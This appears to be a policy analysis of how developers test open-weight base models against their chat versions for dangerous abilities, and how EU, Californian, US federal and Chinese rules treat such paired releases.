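Base models can overtake their trained versions when each has many tries, as Yue and colleagues found in mathematics, but many safety tests allow only one. Meta, for example, reports that Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, on the first attempt. A chat model that leads on the first attempt might not keep that lead after a hundred, at least on tasks where a program can check each answer.

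The chat version and the published base may have had different pretraining. Kimi K2.5, for example, had much more pretraining than the public Kimi K2 base, so tests of the newer chat model would probably overstate the older base's abilities, which is safer than understating them. Tests of a chat model could understate the base's abilities if a developer filtered dangerous material only from the later stages of training and then published an earlier checkpoint.

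A developer could check for most of these problems with modest effort, starting by giving the base and the helpful-only variant the same knowledge tests, including ones that need no instruction following. If the base scored clearly higher, post-training would have hidden or damaged some knowledge, and the chat tests would not be enough. Easy multiple-choice questions would not suffice, because they can miss differences between models. Muse Glimmer scored within two points of Muse Spark on WMDP's biology questions but about 13 points lower on the molecular biology and virology tests, and Meta put the two models' unmitigated risk in different categories.

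The developer could then briefly instruction-tune the base model and repeat the harder tests. It would need a full worst-case study of both versions only if a result came near the limit. The preliminary checks would take a small fraction of the effort OpenAI put into gpt-oss, and the developer already has the checkpoint. It could also state in the model card which checkpoint it tested.

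## How laws and official guidance treat base and tuned versions

European Union guidance treats a base checkpoint and its chat version as two stages of the same model. A developer that publishes both has one set of duties, but must consider both versions when fulfilling those duties. American and Chinese rules are much less specific.

| Law or guidance | Is the base a separate model? | Could tests of the chat version be enough? |
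|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission interprets it | No | Yes, if they match what misusers could do with either version |
| California's SB 53 | Unclear, though its computing total is separate | Probably, because the law doesn't prescribe which version to test |
| US federal report on open weights, 2024 | It names pretrained weights as one type of weights | The report created no duty to test |
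| Chinese proposals, 2026 | They don't distinguish versions | There is no rule yet |

### One model from pretraining onward

The EU's AI Act places duties on any provider that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even for free. Uploading the weights to a public repository counts as putting the model on the market. A language model usually qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. Above $10^{25}$, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

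The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run and including everything the provider does to the model afterwards. Mid-training and post-training therefore don't create a new model. The Commission chose this broad definition because techniques such as distillation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

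The definition covers even very large changes. Kimi K2.5 had about twice as much pretraining as Kimi K2, but it appears to count as a later stage of K2 because Moonshot did all of that pretraining. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, confirms that a provider's own further development never counts as a new model.

For a paired release, the computing from every stage counts towards the same total. If pretraining took $0.9 \times 10^{25}$ operations and post-training another $0.2 \times 10^{25}$, the model, including its base version, is over the systemic-risk threshold, even though pretraining alone stayed below it.

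The first release also sets the deadline for the risk assessment. A developer that publishes the base model in March and the chat version in June has to finish the assessment by the March release, because that release puts the model on the market. The developer also can't avoid the systemic-risk category by pointing to the chat version's refusals, because the European Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption.

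The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, though they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a recall, but for open weights this would remove the download page, not the copies people have already downloaded. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, sent its first requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models released before August 2025, including every Llama model up to Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

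### What the Code of Practice requires for each version

Providers can use the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) to show they comply with the Act. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting of that chapter assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 providers.

In the safety chapter, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. A base checkpoint fits the second category fairly well, although it also lacks the training that made the chat version advanced. A widely used base model could qualify on that basis alone.

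The chapter requires signatories to bring out the model's full abilities, a process called elicitation, but has no separate test for base checkpoints. Testers must at least match the elicitation skill of the misusers in the company's own risk scenarios, and the methods listed include fine-tuning and giving the model tools. They also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only variant if one exists. This is much closer to OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss than to testing a chat model that still refuses.

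Whether a provider must test the base model depends on the provider's risk scenarios. If the scenario is a novice asking questions, a chat version without refusals is a good substitute. But a well-funded team that does its own post-training might start from the base model, and testers have to match what that team could do.

Suppose a developer has signed the code and plans to publish both versions of a model above the $10^{25}$ threshold. The next table shows how the code's main requirements apply to each version.

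| Requirement | Chat version | Base version |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | Test without refusals, using realistic tools and fine-tuning | Test directly if a realistic misuser would start here |
| Test the safeguards | Check whether refusals withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning, as far as the release decision depends on them | Don't rely on the chat version's refusals |
| Describe the versions in a report to the AI Office | Describe its safeguards and risks | Explain how its safeguards and risks differ |
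| Give outside evaluators access | Provide the most capable version and the matching one with the fewest safeguards | The download gives access, but may not replace a helpful-only variant |
| Update the report | Update it before releasing a change that undermines the safety case | Probably do the same if publishing the base later would undermine the safety case |

The code addresses paired releases most directly in its requirements for this report, called a Model Report. The developer must list every version it will make available and explain how they differ in safeguards and systemic risk. It must also compare the estimated risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the model is fully elicited. A report that covered only the chat version would therefore be incomplete.

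A developer could meet its duties by testing the chat version alone, but only if it removed the refusals and trained the model as hard as a realistic misuser would. It would then have to explain in the report why the base is no more dangerous than the variant it tested. The code requires a safety margin for abilities that tests miss, and a developer could use that margin to cover the difference between checkpoints.

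Developers may find it convenient to test the base model before post-training begins. Signatories must run lighter evaluations at chosen points throughout a model's life, such as stages of development, and a developer could choose the end of pretraining as one of these points.

The code also reduces some duties for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with one the developer has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on simple tests of ability and must have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. A base model might meet the first condition easily because it performs badly without instruction training. Its lack of safety tuning is a known difference, so the developer would have to argue that this does not materially increase the risk, perhaps because anyone can remove the chat version's refusals. The developer would then be admitting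 that those refusals give little protection.

### Withholding the base under the code

Developers can also meet the code's requirements by limiting access. The code's examples of safety mitigations include filtering training data, giving vetted users access first and initially keeping the weights private. A developer could therefore publish the chat version, delay the base model and present the delay as a safety measure, but the code doesn't require this.

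The code's rules on theft are less effective for a base model that the developer withholds. Signatories must protect unreleased weights unless the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. This comparison applies to individual versions, and a base model tested without further tuning would probably be less capable than its own published chat version. A developer could therefore withhold a base model for safety reasons and have no duty under the code to protect it from theft.

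The code's commitments apply only to companies that sign it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported Meta's refusal to sign in July 2025. A company outside the code still has to comply with the Act, and the Commission expects it to explain how, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's. It may also receive more requests for information.

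### What the open-source exemption removes

Many paired releases involve models below the systemic-risk threshold, and the Act exempts some of these from part of the paperwork. If the weights are public under a free and open-source licence, the provider doesn't have to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities, including test results
- prepare documentation for companies that build on the model
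- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere

The EU AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation requirements if they publish basic information about the model's abilities, limitations and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The Act doesn't require the developer of a small paired release under Apache 2.0 to document safety tests of either version. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, even if they have an open licence.

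The licence conditions exclude some well-known open models. The Commission rules out research-only terms and extra conditions for companies with many users, so the Llama licences fail because of their 700-million-user limit. Requiring personal data in return for access can also disqualify a model, unless the provider uses the data only for security, so Meta's request for contact details might be a problem too.

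Under these conditions, a developer has limited room to treat a base more cautiously than its chat version. It may verify users' identities for safety reasons, and it may forbid particularly dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate. But a licence that limited the base to research would not count as open-source under the Act. The guidelines don't address models whose two versions have different licences, as with MosaicML's MPT-7B. Since the Commission treats the versions as one model, a restrictive licence on either could put the exemption for both in doubt.

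### When somebody else trains the base

The Commission applies a different test to outsiders who train a published base model. They generally become the provider of a new model only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. When they train the same weights, that is roughly a third of the original number of tokens. The Swallow team trained gpt-oss on another 400 billion tokens, which would exceed the threshold only if the original training had used fewer than 1.2 trillion.

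Outsiders who don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it use a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of $10^{25}$ operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ if it doesn't. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use that much compute.

According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, institutions have quickly and materially changed the abilities of open pretrained models with modest data and far less than a third of the original training compute. Teaching a base model to follow instructions without ever refusing would be such a change, but the person who did it would almost never become a provider under the Act.

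That leaves the responsibility with the original developer. The Commission set the one-third limit because a provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, and instruction training is the most predictable modification of a base model.

### The United States

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a study of open model weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration received 332 comments, and its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions at that time nor ruled them out for the future.

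The agency advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew, possibly by restricting access to some models. It recommended supporting research, requiring audits if appropriate, and tracking how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the report is now mainly of historical interest.

NTIA distinguished pretrained weights, intermediate checkpoints and fine-tuned weights, but its main recommendations treated them alike. Its definition of a dual-use model, which came from Biden's executive order, suits base models better than many company frameworks do. The definition covers any large model that performs well at dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, even if the model has safeguards. A developer couldn't have excluded a base model merely because it followed instructions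 badly.

Federal export controls have not covered published weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a January 2025 rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. A developer could therefore have avoided the licence requirement for a base model by publishing its weights. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

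California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, regulates frontier models. The law defines a frontier model as a broadly trained model that used more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model".

The chat version's total therefore includes its base's pretraining, but the base's total excludes later post-training. If pretraining took $0.9 \times 10^{26}$ operations and post-training took $0.2 \times 10^{26}$, the chat version would be a frontier model in California but the base apparently would not. The EU would count both stages as one model.

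A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Publishing weights counts as deployment, because the law's definition includes making a model available for modification or copying. A base model above the threshold would therefore need a report. The law doesn't specify which checkpoint to test, so a developer could rely on tests of the chat version if its own framework allowed this.

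Few open models are likely to be covered. Meta reported using $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the EU threshold but well below California's. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per token for each parameter in use, so Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion parameters in use, would pass the EU threshold at about 40 trillion tokens and California's at about 400 trillion. Extensive reinforcement learning would add to the total number of operations.

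### China

Chinese officials and legal scholars have discussed dividing open-weight models into tiers, but the government had not written such tiers into law by August 2026. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University made in May at a meeting convened by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court.

| Proposed category | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
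| Basic and general-purpose technology | Registration with the authorities |
| Strategic and frontier technology | Security assessment and export controls |
| Core technology affecting national security | No open release in principle, or only a tightly limited one |

By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the same logic to the public. The Ministry of Commerce had also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

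The tiers depend on a model's abilities and sensitivity, and Cheung and Wang mention no separate treatment for base versions. Another scholar, Huang Li, has proposed a list of models that developers may not publish, including any whose weights someone could use to work out how to make biological or chemical weapons. This standard would apply equally to base and chat versions, because it concerns what people could do with the weights.

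In practice, the Chinese government has allowed developers to release very capable base models. The open release of DeepSeek V4 included its base model. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials didn't consider open distribution of V4 an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped it.

If officials become more worried, they may require safeguards instead of banning open releases. Webster notes that China's developing rules for generative AI cover training data, post-training and online services. For a paired release, the stage officials chose to regulate would matter a great deal, because a rule about post-training would not apply to the base model.
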